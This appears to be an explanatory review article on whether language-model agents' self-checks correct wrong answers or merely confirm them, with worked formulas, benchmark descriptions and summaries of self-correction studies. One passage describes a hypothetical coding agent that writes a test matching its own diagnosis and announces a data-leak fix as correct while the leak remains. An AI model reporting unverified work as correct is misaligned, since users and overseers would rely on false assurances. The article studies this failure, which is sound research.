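# Self-verification in language-model agents: does re-checking an answer correct it or confirm it?

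## What does it mean for an agent to check its own answer?

A language model takes in text and writes a continuation of it. A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, such as a search engine or a command line on which it can run programs. Willison (2025), in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, says that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes a similar loop for its own coding agent, in which the model reads the request, calls tools, receives the results, and repeats this until the task is complete. A chatbot, by contrast, answers and waits for the next message.

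A tool call is a request that the model writes in a fixed format, such as a search query or a command. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the context, which is the text the model reads before each step. The trajectory is the full record of reasoning, tool calls and results on one task. Most agents reach a candidate answer, their first complete answer or solution, at some point in the trajectory. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, place the candidate answer at the earliest point when the agent could submit its work for grading, whether or not the work is correct. A plan or a half-written file does not count. Self-verification is any check the agent makes of its candidate answer before it finishes.

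### One question, from first search to final answer

*Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this in part of a trajectory. The agent had to name a cartoon shown on television in the 1990s. One character had several heads, and its voice actor had also appeared in a soap opera. One of the creators won awards in two decades, and a creator's work appeared on the cover of an album by a 1980s band. One of the production companies was founded in the 1970s and made several cartoons with animal characters.

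The agent began by searching for a 1990s cartoon with a many-headed character and a soap-opera voice actor. After several searches, it wrote that *Animaniacs* fitted the details best, and it was ready to stop with that as its candidate answer. The researchers' program then offered it up to 15 more searches and encouraged it to try other routes. The agent searched again with a longer query that now included the studio from the 1970s.

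That query searched for the cartoon from scratch, without mentioning *Animaniacs*. The agent could also have tested the candidate directly by looking up which companies produced *Animaniacs* and when they began. In both cases, the agent compares the new results with what it already has and eventually submits a final answer, which may differ from the one it started with.

Compare the candidate answer with the final answer, and there are four possible outcomes:

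| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate answer right | Right kept | Right spoiled |
| Candidate answer wrong | Wrong corrected | Wrong kept |

If *Animaniacs* is the correct title, further searching can't improve the answer and might make it wrong. If it is the wrong title, the agent might find the right one, keep *Animaniacs*, or switch to a different wrong title. The last two outcomes both count as "wrong kept". Checking raises accuracy only when it corrects more answers than it makes wrong.

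When an agent re-checks an answer and keeps it, a user may not be able to tell whether the answer was right ("right kept") or wrong ("wrong kept"). In both cases the agent searches again, finds no problem and repeats its answer, presumably with a little more confidence. The agent can't tell the two cases apart either, because it has only its own evidence to go on.

### How checks differ

Some checks bring in new evidence and some do not. Luo and colleagues reproduce a clear example of the first kind. The language model GLM-5.2 had to complete a proof that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n* for all natural numbers in Coq, a system that accepts a proof only if every step follows. The agent filled in the two missing parts and ran the Coq compiler, which rejected a line in the *n* = 0 case because the agent had applied an equation in the wrong direction. The agent rewrote the line, compiled the file again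 without errors and stopped. The agent's plan had shown no doubt about that line, and the correction depended on the compiler, which is outside the model.

In a check without new evidence, the model only re-reads or redoes its own reasoning. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version. In its example, a user asks for politicians born in New York, and the model's draft includes Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg. The model then writes a short question about each name, answers from memory, without a search engine, that Clinton was born in Chicago and Bloomberg in Boston, and revises the list. When the method works, it is because a model often answers a short, direct question correctly after getting the same fact wrong in the middle of a long list.

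A check can produce new evidence that is weak. Luo and colleagues count a command as verification even if it only confirms that a file exists, though they do not count a bare statement that the work looks correct. An agent can therefore verify its work by their definition and still learn almost nothing about whether its answer is right.

Checks also differ in what the checker can see. In a same-context check, the model works in the conversation that produced the answer, with its earlier searches and arguments in view. In a fresh-context check, the same model or another one starts a new conversation without the earlier reasoning. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) describes a simple way to do this, in which the user produces a piece of work in one session and copies only the finished text into a new one. The model in the new session looks for problems such as factual errors, contradictions and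 omissions, and its findings are used to revise the work. In a course for programmers, Anthropic recommends that the model test its work while working, and suggests a fresh-context verifier for the final check so that the verdict "is not colored by the assumptions that produced the code."

A model can check its answer in a fresh context without gaining any new evidence. In one variant of Chain-of-Verification, the model answers each checking question in a separate prompt that leaves out the draft, but it still answers from memory. It is also uncertain how much a fresh context helps. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 pieces of its own work, each with five planted errors. On a score that rewards finding errors and penalises false reports, reviews in a fresh session reached 28.6% and reviews in the original session 27.1%, a gap that could easily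 be due to chance. The fresh reviewer also did not see the original request, which makes the comparison harder still to interpret.

A check can lead to revision, which means changing the one answer the agent has, as in the cartoon and Coq examples, or to selection, which means choosing among several answers produced independently. Zeng and colleagues ran the same agent on the same question up to 32 times and gave the answers to a verifier, which was also a search agent but with different instructions. The verifier had to list every condition in the question, search for evidence on each, and report the share of conditions that the evidence confirmed. An answer that met four conditions out of five would score 0.8. They then took the answer with the highest score, or used the scores as weights in a vote.

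Revision can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Selection leaves the answers unchanged, but the verifier may choose a wrong answer over a correct one, and selection cannot help if all 32 attempts are wrong.

### Why checking ought to be easier than solving

The case for self-verification starts from the fact that checking an answer can be easier than finding one. Filling in a hard Sudoku can take an hour of trial and error, but checking that each row, column and box of a completed grid contains every digit once takes a minute or two. Bonato (2018) uses Sudoku to introduce the P versus NP problem, a famous open question in computer science about this gap. Any problem that a computer can solve quickly is also one whose solutions it can check quickly, but nobody knows whether the reverse holds.

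Many search questions have answers that are easier to check than to find. Zeng and colleagues give an example from BrowseComp, a collection of questions about hard-to-find facts. It asks for a 1992 video game from a series whose first game appeared in a well-known book of records, whose third inspired a later sequel, and whose fifth was the first with a Chinese dub. An agent has to work through a large number of titles and series to find the game. Once it has a candidate title, it can look up the release year, record, sequel and dub in turn, and reject the title if any clue clearly fails. Zeng and colleagues found that agents use fewer searches to check such answers than to find them.

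Checking an answer takes less work than finding it only when the question contains clues to check the answer against. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a question about how many tokens (the fragments of text that models read) OpenAI's codex-1 agent could take in as of 18 May 2025. The answer is 192,000. To confirm it, an agent has to find a reliable page that states the number, which is the same task as answering the question in the first place.

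Some tasks are harder to check than to do. A programmer can write a working login page in an afternoon, but showing that it has no security holes means considering every input an attacker might try, and a test covers only the inputs its writer thought of. Coding agents often face a milder form of this problem, when a program passes every test the agent wrote but fails on a case the agent left out.

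Even when a question has many clues, an agent has the advantage only if it tests the clues its answer might fail. If *Animaniacs* fits the decade and two or three of the other clues, an agent that looks up only those clues will find support for it each time. Checking the clue that *Animaniacs* is most likely to fail would be a quick and decisive test, but nothing forces the agent to choose that clue.

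### Why a check can fail anyway

An auditor is useful because the auditor did not keep the books. When a model checks itself, much of that separation is missing.

The same model writes and checks the answer, so if it has learned a false date, it will accept that date again when it checks. A search engine should help because it brings in pages the model did not write, but the model still chooses what to search for. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts with every tool switched off, so on many of these questions an agent may have a guess at the answer before it searches. For every model whose searches the researchers traced, more than half the queries were built on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a retrieved page. An agent that searches this way can use the web mainly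 to look for support for a guess.

When an agent checks its answer in the same context, the check shares the earlier reasoning as well as the model's knowledge. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that models tend to repeat their own false statements when those statements are in the context, so they tried hiding the draft. Lecture slides from UT Austin give a hypothetical example from programming. A user reports that stored data is leaking from one customer to another. The agent changes a file, adds a test, runs the test suite and, when everything passes, announces that the fix is correct. But the agent wrote the test to match its own diagnosis, so if that diagnosis is wrong, the test will pass even though the leak remains. According to the slides, a model's helpful tone also tends to drift towards approval.

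A separate checker can also make the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose an agent gets 30 questions in 100 wrong. A checker whose mistakes are unrelated to the agent's might miss a third of those errors, leaving ten. If the checker goes wrong for the same reasons as the agent, it can approve all 30. Using a different model as the checker reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Song cites an analysis by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, largely on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four options and random guessing, the figure would be about a third.

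Self-checks may still work in practice, but the ease of checking a Sudoku doesn't prove that they work for agents, because anyone who checks a Sudoku applies fixed rules that don't depend on who filled in the grid.

### The benchmarks

To tell which of the four outcomes occurred, researchers need tasks whose right answers they know but the agent does not. Much of the evidence comes from three benchmarks, which are collections of such tasks.

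*LakeQA* (2026) explains that people wrote each of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions by starting with a known fact and adding clues until only that fact fitted. They also made sure that a handful of simple searches would not reveal the answer, and made the question harder if another person could find it within ten minutes.

TerminalBench evaluates agents on command-line work such as compiling code, training models and configuring systems. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark's 89 tasks, each of which has a written instruction, a self-contained computing environment, a reference solution and a set of tests that determine whether the agent succeeded.

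*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests how well agents repair software. It contains 2,294 real problem reports from 12 public Python projects. For each report, the agent has to change the project's code so that the problem goes away and nothing else breaks. Researchers now often use SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks with clearer descriptions and more reliable tests (*Kozuchi Agent*, 2026). The tests that decide the result are hidden, so to check its repair before submitting it, an agent has to come up with its own tests.

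## How is a check that corrects told apart from one that only confirms?

When an agent starts with a wrong answer and ends with a wrong answer, there are two ways its check may have failed. The agent may have missed the error, or it may have noticed the error and failed to fix it. To separate these cases, researchers need to know what the check concluded as well as whether the answer was right. Luo and colleagues set the two side by side:

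| | Check flags an error | Check passes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate answer wrong | Detected error | Missed error |
| Candidate answer right | False alarm | Correct pass |

One study puts checks that time out or give no usable result in a separate category, but fewer than 1% of its checks ended that way.

Four rates describe how a check performs:

- The detection rate, *d*, is the share of wrong candidate answers that the check flags.
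- The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of right candidate answers that the check flags.
- The repair rate, *r*, is the share of detected errors that the agent turns into right answers.
- The last rate, *b*, is the chance that a false alarm leads the agent to spoil a right answer.

An agent can repair a wrong answer by luck. If it learns that its answer to a four-option question is wrong and picks one of the other three at random, it will be right a third of the time. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, isolated the repair step by telling older models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 when their answers were wrong. Some models then did better than a random reshuffle of answers, and others did worse. On a yes/no question, an agent that acts on a flag can only switch its answer, so *r* and *b* are both 100%, and the check's effect depends entirely on whether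 the agent flags wrong answers or correct ones.

### Accuracy after one check

Let *A* be the share of candidate answers that are right, and assume that the agent leaves an answer alone once it passes the check. The agent then spoils a share *fb* of its right answers and corrects a share *dr* of its wrong ones. Accuracy after the check is

*A*′ = *A*(1 − *fb*) + (1 − *A*)*dr*

Take a check that detects 60% of errors and raises a false alarm on 10% of right answers (*d* = 0.6, *f* = 0.1). The agent repairs half the errors it detects and spoils half the right answers it doubts (*r* = *b* = 0.5). Here is what happens over 1,000 tasks, for an agent that starts with 30% of its answers right and for one that starts with 90% right:

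| | Start at 30% | Start at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the check | 300 | 900 |
| Right answers spoiled | 15 | 45 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 210 | 30 |
| Right after the check | 495 | 885 |

The same check raises one agent's accuracy from 30% to 49.5% but lowers another's from 90% to 88.5%, because the more accurate agent has few wrong answers to fix and many right answers that the check can make wrong.

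Between these cases lies a starting accuracy at which corrections and spoiled answers cancel out. Setting (1 − *A*)*dr* equal to *Afb* gives this break-even point:

*A*∗ = *dr* / (*dr* + *fb*)

In the example, the starting accuracy at which the check makes no overall difference is 0.30 / 0.35, or about 86%. An agent that starts below this level gains accuracy from the check, and one that starts above it loses accuracy.

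*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same balance from only two rates: the share of wrong answers that become right (the correction rate) and the share of right answers that become wrong (the spoiling rate). If the agent leaves passed answers unchanged, these rates are *dr* and *fb*. Reitich's version also holds when the agent changes an answer that passed, because it counts every change, whatever the reason. The correction rate needed to break even rises quickly with accuracy, from three times the spoiling rate at 75% accuracy to 19 times at 95%. An agent with 95% accuracy that spoils more than one in 19 of its right answers will therefore lose accuracy even if it corrects every error.

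*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports two results that show the effect in real models, each reviewing its own answers without new evidence. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 381 of its 1,089 wrong answers (35.0%) and changed 44 of its 230 right answers to wrong ones (19.1%). Its accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points. On BoolQ, a benchmark of yes/no questions about short passages, Llama-3.1-70B also corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers (122 of 349). It changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones, but because it had 2,921 right answers, that added 159 errors and its accuracy fell by 1.1 points.

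A model can do better than that with a lower correction rate. On the same BoolQ questions, Olmo-3.1-32B corrected only 20.7% of its errors, but it changed just 1.4% of its right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy rose by 1.7 points.

A stricter check usually raises both *d* and *f*, because it finds more fault with right and wrong answers alike. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024), which proposed separate measures for keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones, found a trade-off between the two when prompts changed a model's behaviour. Suppose a stricter prompt raises detection from 60% to 80% but also raises false alarms from 10% to 30%, with *r* and *b* still at one half. For an agent that starts at 30% accuracy, the stricter check gives a final accuracy of 53.5%, compared with 49.5% for the original. For an agent that starts at 80%, the original check raises accuracy to 82%, while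 the stricter one lowers it to 76%. The best level of strictness therefore depends on how often the agent is right to begin with.

### Checking again and again

If an agent repeats the check and the four rates stay the same in every round, accuracy moves towards the break-even point from whichever side it started on. Each round multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − *dr* − *fb*. In the example, the break-even point is 86% and the factor is 0.65. An agent that starts at 30% rises to 49.5%, 62%, 70% and 76% over four rounds, and one that starts at 90% falls to 88.5%, 87.5% and 86.9% over three.

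Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) published this result in different notation in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. Their "confidence level" is the share of right answers that stay right after a round, 1 − *fb*, and their "critique score" is the share of wrong answers corrected, *dr*. They measured both rates in a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the measured curves for models such as Llama3-8B and GPT-4 Turbo, on tasks that included maths, coding and general knowledge. They also varied the accuracy of Llama3-8B's starting answers from 0% to 100%, and the model ended at about the same accuracy each time. When they prompted it with "Are you sure?" on GSM8K, its accuracy started above its limit and fell round by round.

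Yang and colleagues write that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction", which is correction without outside feedback. That conclusion doesn't follow from the mathematics alone. If a model corrects only 5% of its wrong answers per round but changes just one in a thousand right answers to a wrong one, its accuracy approaches 98%, although getting close takes many rounds. Their pessimism is based on the rates they measured, in models from 2024 or earlier.

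The assumption of constant rates is also more plausible in their experiments than in an agent, because their model saw only its latest answer in each round. An agent that checks its work repeatedly in the same context also sees its previous checks, and having approved an answer once may make it more likely to approve it again.

An agent tends to fix its easy errors first, which leaves the harder ones for later rounds. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model stopped improving after one round, with 20% of its errors corrected, while GPT-3.5 and a Claude model kept improving through the third round and reached 68% and 61%. The paper attributes this to stronger models making fewer but deeper mistakes. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's, and a model can often fix a slip by redoing the calculation. If this holds more widely,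 a better model gains less from checking itself, because it has fewer errors to correct and corrects a smaller share of them.

*Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy rarely rose after the first one or two rounds and often fluctuated slightly instead. The models may have reached their limit, or they may have been unable to fix the errors that remained, and an accuracy curve looks much the same in both cases.

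A researcher also can't measure the rates for one kind of check and reuse them for another. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 programs that it had written and that had passed their tests. It broke 28 of them. When the prompt also included material on the task from another model, Mistral, Llama broke 100 of the same programs, judged by the same tests. The experiment included only working programs, so it can't show whether Mistral's material would have helped to fix broken ones.

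### How much a pass is worth

A user who receives an answer that has passed a check usually wants to know how likely it is to be right. This is pass reliability. Right answers that pass make up a share *A*(1 − *f*) of all answers, and wrong answers that pass make up (1 − *A*)(1 − *d*), so

pass reliability = *A*(1 − *f*) / [*A*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *A*)(1 − *d*)]

In the example of 1,000 tasks with the original check, an agent that starts at 30% accuracy has 270 right answers and 280 wrong ones pass, so only 49% of passed answers are right. If it starts at 90%, 810 right answers and 40 wrong ones pass, which raises this share, the pass reliability, to 95%. The formula also comes close to what Luo and colleagues observed in command-line agents. Their average rates give a pass reliability of about 52%, and they measured 51.5%.

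Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, expresses the same relationship in odds. A pass multiplies the odds that an answer is right by (1 − *f*)/(1 − *d*), which is 2.25 in the example, so it raises odds of 3 to 7 to slightly less than even. If *d* equals *f*, the multiplier is 1 and a pass leaves the odds unchanged, however thorough the check looked.

Of the 550 answers that pass the first check, 270 are right and 280 are wrong. If a second check errs independently of the first, it passes 243 of the right answers and 112 of the wrong ones, and pass reliability (the share of passing answers that are right) rises from 49% to about 68%. If the second check always gives the same verdict as the first, all 550 answers pass again and reliability stays at 49%. If it passes the same 280 wrong answers but rejects 10% of the right ones, 243 right and 280 wrong answers remain, and reliability falls to 46%.

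Real checks probably fall somewhere between independence and repetition. Han (2026) models this case in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*. In Han's model, some errors are more convincing than others, so each check removes mostly the obvious ones and leaves a harder set for the next. In one calculation, half the answers are right at the start, and each check catches 70% of errors on average and never rejects a right answer. If the checks were independent, an answer that passed five of them would be right 99.8% of the time. With a moderate correlation of 0.3 between verdicts on the same wrong answer, it would be right 95.3% of the time, which means about 20 times as many wrong answers among those that pass.

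If the check can never catch some errors, repeating it can raise reliability only up to a limit. For example, if it can never catch one in ten wrong answers, an agent that starts at 30% would reach a pass reliability of only 81%, even with endless checking and no false alarms. Han tested the theory only on simulated data, so it describes the effect shared blind spots would have, but not how large they are in any particular agent.

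*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gives some idea of how much models' errors overlap, though its models judged other material instead of their own answers. Nine models labeled the same roughly 1,000 items, and together they provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected.

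*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring how often the checker accepts errors that the agent really makes. Errors that a researcher has planted, like those in Song's experiment with Claude Opus 4.6, may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also cites a result on approving payments that shows why the source of a verdict matters. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources of evidence blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4%.

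### Why counting confirmations isn't enough

A check can catch most errors and still leave most answers unchanged. Suppose a study finds that agents keep their original answer in 85% of re-checks. If 90% of the original answers were right, the check in the running example, which catches 60% of errors, would also pass 85% of answers, and a perfect check would pass 90%.

Two checks can confirm the same share of answers but correct different shares of the wrong ones. Suppose both confirm 85% of answers, but one catches 60% of the errors while the other flags answers at random and catches only 15%. If the agent repairs half of the errors each check catches, the first check corrects 30% of wrong answers and the random one 7.5%. Telling them apart therefore requires measuring the share of wrong answers that get corrected.

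The share of wrong answers a check corrects needs to be reported with the share of right answers it changes to wrong ones. An agent that reversed its answer to every yes/no question would correct 100% of its errors, but it would also get every question wrong that it had first answered correctly.

Both figures require researchers to grade the candidate answer and the final answer for each task and keep the two grades paired, because total scores before and after the check don't show how many answers were corrected or spoiled. Reitich illustrates this with an older result from Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 GSM8K questions correctly at first and 183 after reviewing its own work. Nine answers were wrong at first. GPT-4 may have corrected none of them and spoiled eight right answers, a correction rate of 0%, or corrected all nine and spoiled 17, a correction rate of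 100%.

Comparing the answers to each question before and after a check shows whether it corrected any of them or only confirmed them. The total number of right answers can hide corrections when the check also spoils answers. In Zhang's records for Phi-4-reasoning-plus on GSM8K, the model corrected 27 answers and spoiled 31, so its total fell only from 1,220 to 1,216. OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers both before and after, and none of its answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

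A chatbot's candidate answer is easy to grade because the text is still there, but a coding agent overwrites its own files as it works, so its candidate may no longer exist by the end of a task. To recover it, Luo and colleagues had three language models read each trajectory and mark the tool call that completed the candidate. They then replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the benchmark's own tests on the result. The replay gave a usable grade in 98% of the cases they tried.

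## Does re-checking help when the model gets no new evidence?

Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether intrinsic self-correction works, meaning whether a model can improve its answer by reviewing it without new evidence. Much of the disagreement stems from differences in the kind of error the model faces and in whether the question contains something to test the answer against.

### The 2023 experiments

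In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated two of several early methods that seemed to show models could fix their own reasoning, and found that the gains depended on the answer key. After each attempt, the researchers' program compared the model's answer with the correct one and stopped if they matched. The model therefore could not change a right answer to a wrong one, so accuracy could rise but not fall.

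With this rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. But each question has five options and the model had up to two more tries, so guessing at random among the remaining options would have raised its accuracy to about 88%. The rule also requires the answer key, so it has little use in practice.

Huang and colleagues then ran the test without the answer key. Each model answered, reviewed its answer, and answered again, keeping or changing its first answer without being told whether it was right. The figures below are percentages of right answers.

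| | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama-2-70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

Some of these drops are small. GPT-4 answered a sample of 200 questions per benchmark, so a 2.5-point drop is five questions. But no model scored higher after re-checking, and two models' scores fell sharply. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was right. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, and it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

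They also raised an objection that applies to many later studies: a review takes extra computation, so it should be compared with other methods that use the same amount. On GSM8K, three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated their answers reached 83.0% accuracy using nine responses in total, while a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

### Does a neutral prompt fix the problem?

One of the 2023 prompts included the instruction "find problems with your answer", which strongly hints that there are some. *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 correctly answers "field" when asked where you can find a snake in tall grass. When instructed to find problems, it responds that snakes also live in forests and changes its answer to "tropical forest". It keeps "field" when given a neutral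 prompt to verify whether that is the most appropriate answer.

Liu and colleagues also set the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how random the choice of each next word is. If a model has a 70% probability of keeping its answer at a temperature of one, it will abandon the answer 30% of the time at that setting, but never at zero.

With both changes, GPT-3.5 no longer lost accuracy on CommonSenseQA, as long as it had reasoned step by step before its first answer. Its accuracy rose from 75.92% to 76.00% when the prompt let it give its verdict before its reasons, and to 76.49% when the prompt asked for the reasons first. On the benchmark's 1,221 questions, those gains amount to one and seven more correct answers. The reply is good evidence that the prompt caused much of GPT-3.5's collapse, but weak evidence that reviewing an answer improves it. Temperature also can't explain every drop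 in accuracy, because Huang and colleagues had already run Llama-2 at temperature zero, with a prompt saying that the answer could be correct or incorrect, and it still lost 18.5 points on GSM8K after one review.

A larger experiment from 2026 supports the same conclusion. Zhang gave 11 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) the same first answers to BoolQ's yes/no questions and varied only the wording of the review prompt. All five wordings lowered average accuracy. The neutral one lowered it least, and wordings that pushed harder for a change made more correct answers wrong than they corrected. Always accepting the revised answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and benchmark, including 20 of the 28 that used BoolQ.

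### What reasoning models do after their first answer

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it replies. After reaching an answer, it often checks its work without being asked, writing something like "wait" and going through the problem again, sometimes several times.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured what re-checking achieves. They ran eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks and collected 3,427 solutions from each model. The benchmarks range from Math500, where the best models get over 95% right, to AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, which each have 30 hard competition problems.

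A separate model, gpt-oss-120b, found the candidate answers by reading each solution line by line and marking every line that answered the problem or came within one trivial step of doing so. For example, if a problem asks for the last three digits of *N* and a line gives *N* as 7000456, the model records 456. The researchers counted everything after the first marked line as reflection. Human annotators checked 100 solutions and accepted 94% of the 426 extracted answers.

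The models kept the same answer from one candidate to the next more than 90% of the time. For most models, fewer than 2% of these steps turned a wrong answer into a right one. Final answers were 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first answers, and the models used 16.8% to 47.8% of their tokens on the reflection that produced this gain.

Kang and colleagues conclude that reflection mostly confirms a model's first answer. It does, but a perfect check would also have confirmed most first answers from the strongest model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, because 89.1% of them were right. The counting method also raises the share of confirmations, because each repetition of a right answer counts as another confirmation, and Qwen3-8B stated an answer about seven times per solution on Math500.

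It is more useful to ask what happened to the answers that were wrong at first. The appendix doesn't pair first and final answers, so it gives only a net figure: the gain in accuracy divided by the share of first answers that were wrong. Averaged over the five benchmarks, this comes to between 7% and 19%, depending on the model. The average hides a large difference between easy and hard problems:

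| | Math500, first → final accuracy | Net share of errors fixed | AIME 2024, first → final accuracy | Net share of errors fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 95.2% → 98.4% | 67% | 89.6% → 90.0% | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.2% → 97.4% | 67% | 81.7% → 82.1% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90.9% → 93.9% | 33% | 76.4% → 78.5% | 9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 85.2% → 90.8% | 38% | 53.3% → 52.1% | −3% |

So the claim that reflection rarely corrects anything holds up well for AIME 2024 but rather badly for Math500. The Math500 figures probably overstate how often the models correct themselves. If the extractor gets 6% of candidates wrong, it will sometimes mistake an intermediate value for a first answer, and the model's next line will then look like a correction. Fewer than 8% of Qwen3-8B's first answers were marked wrong, so a few such mistakes can distort the figures a lot. Some of the correction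 still seems real, because when the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, it scored 94.4% on Math500 instead of 97.4%.

Models also re-check right answers for reasons that have little to do with finding errors. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) made reasoning models answer without reasoning, then compared these guesses with the answers the models reached by reasoning. The guesses were poor. DeepSeek-R1 got 3.3% of AIME 2024 right without reasoning and 76.7% with it. Yet the more the guess differed from the reasoned answer, the longer the model reasoned. When the researchers deleted the question from the prompt as soon as a smaller model had reached its first answer, the reasoning that followed shrank by 31% to 53%, with little loss of accuracy. A model may therefore keep re-checking a right answer because it conflicts with an inaccurate first guess.

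A model's written reasoning also doesn't fully show what the model has already concluded. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could often predict a model's final answer from its internal activity well before the answer was clear from the text, especially on easy questions.

### Training on solutions with more reflection

Models trained on reflective solutions do better, which is odd if reflection fixes so little. To investigate, Kang and colleagues took long solutions that stated the correct answer at least seven times and cut them off after the first, second, and so on up to the sixth candidate answer. This gave six training sets of equal token count, and they trained Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each.

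Models trained on solutions cut off at the sixth answer scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on solutions cut off at the first. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and reflection after the first answer for only 0.3. When the training solutions came from DeepSeek-R1 instead of Qwen3-8B, first answers accounted for 2.65 points and reflection for 1.15. Kang and colleagues suggest that training on reflective solutions improves first answers because it shows the model several ways to solve the same problem.

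They then tried to teach correction directly, using five more training sets in which the share of problems whose solution corrected a wrong answer ranged from 0% to 100%. Changing the share made no visible difference. After a trained model stated a wrong answer, its next answer was right only 4% to 6% of the time. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training rewards right answers, showed a similar pattern. One 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.7 points from better first answers and 0.1 from reflection.

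### Errors that someone else put there

In a different experiment, models look much better at catching mistakes. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution to a maths problem. Another model then inserted an error, such as a misplaced decimal point or a division in place of a multiplication. The original model continued from the altered text as if it had written all of it.

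In one example, a worker earns 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime, and the altered text has 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B first calculates with 1.5, then corrects the rate to the problem's 1.2 and redoes the calculation. DeepSeek-R1 was the best at recovering from such errors. It solved 96.4% of GSM8K problems normally and 89.3% with an error planted in its own opening lines. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 96.4% to 43.1%, and Command R7B, the smallest model, fell from 88.0% to 10.8%.

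DeepSeek-R1's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models can't notice mistakes in their own text. But the planted mistakes were unusually easy to notice. The correct number was often in the problem a few lines above, and the model would probably not have made the error itself. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that planted errors may make the task artificially simple. Kang and colleagues instead counted wrong answers that the model had reached in its own full attempt at the problem. A model that misunderstands a problem is likely to misunderstand it again when it re-reads it, but it has no particular tendency to repeat someone else's slip.

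The low scores are as informative as the high ones, because they show that most of the models Silver and colleagues tested missed a large share of errors that were about as easy to catch as errors get.

The style of the text containing the error also mattered. QwQ 32B Preview, another reasoning model, solved 66.4% of GSM8K problems when the error was planted in an opening it had written itself, but only 24.0% when another model had written the opening. It seems to have started checking itself only when the text resembled its own writing.

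### Errors that the model knows about

Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, studied whether models can repair errors rather than whether they can detect them. They asked eight models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, to invent questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The new questions had to work the same way without copying existing ones.

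Each model wrote four questions, and three language models graded them. When a question failed, the model that wrote it had to explain the failure, write itself advice and try again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%.

This apparent success for reflection has the same weakness as the early studies with the answer key. Only failed questions went back for a second attempt, so the score could not fall. The models replaced about 27% of their failed questions with valid ones. Retrying without written advice did about as well as two of the three kinds of advice.

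Weatherhead and colleagues focus more on the failures. Of the second attempts that failed, 85% failed for the same reason as the first, often because the model had again copied an existing puzzle. In one case, o4-mini submitted a well-known riddle about lily pads, wrongly reasoning that it was not part of the test. On its second attempt, it submitted the same riddle with the same justification.

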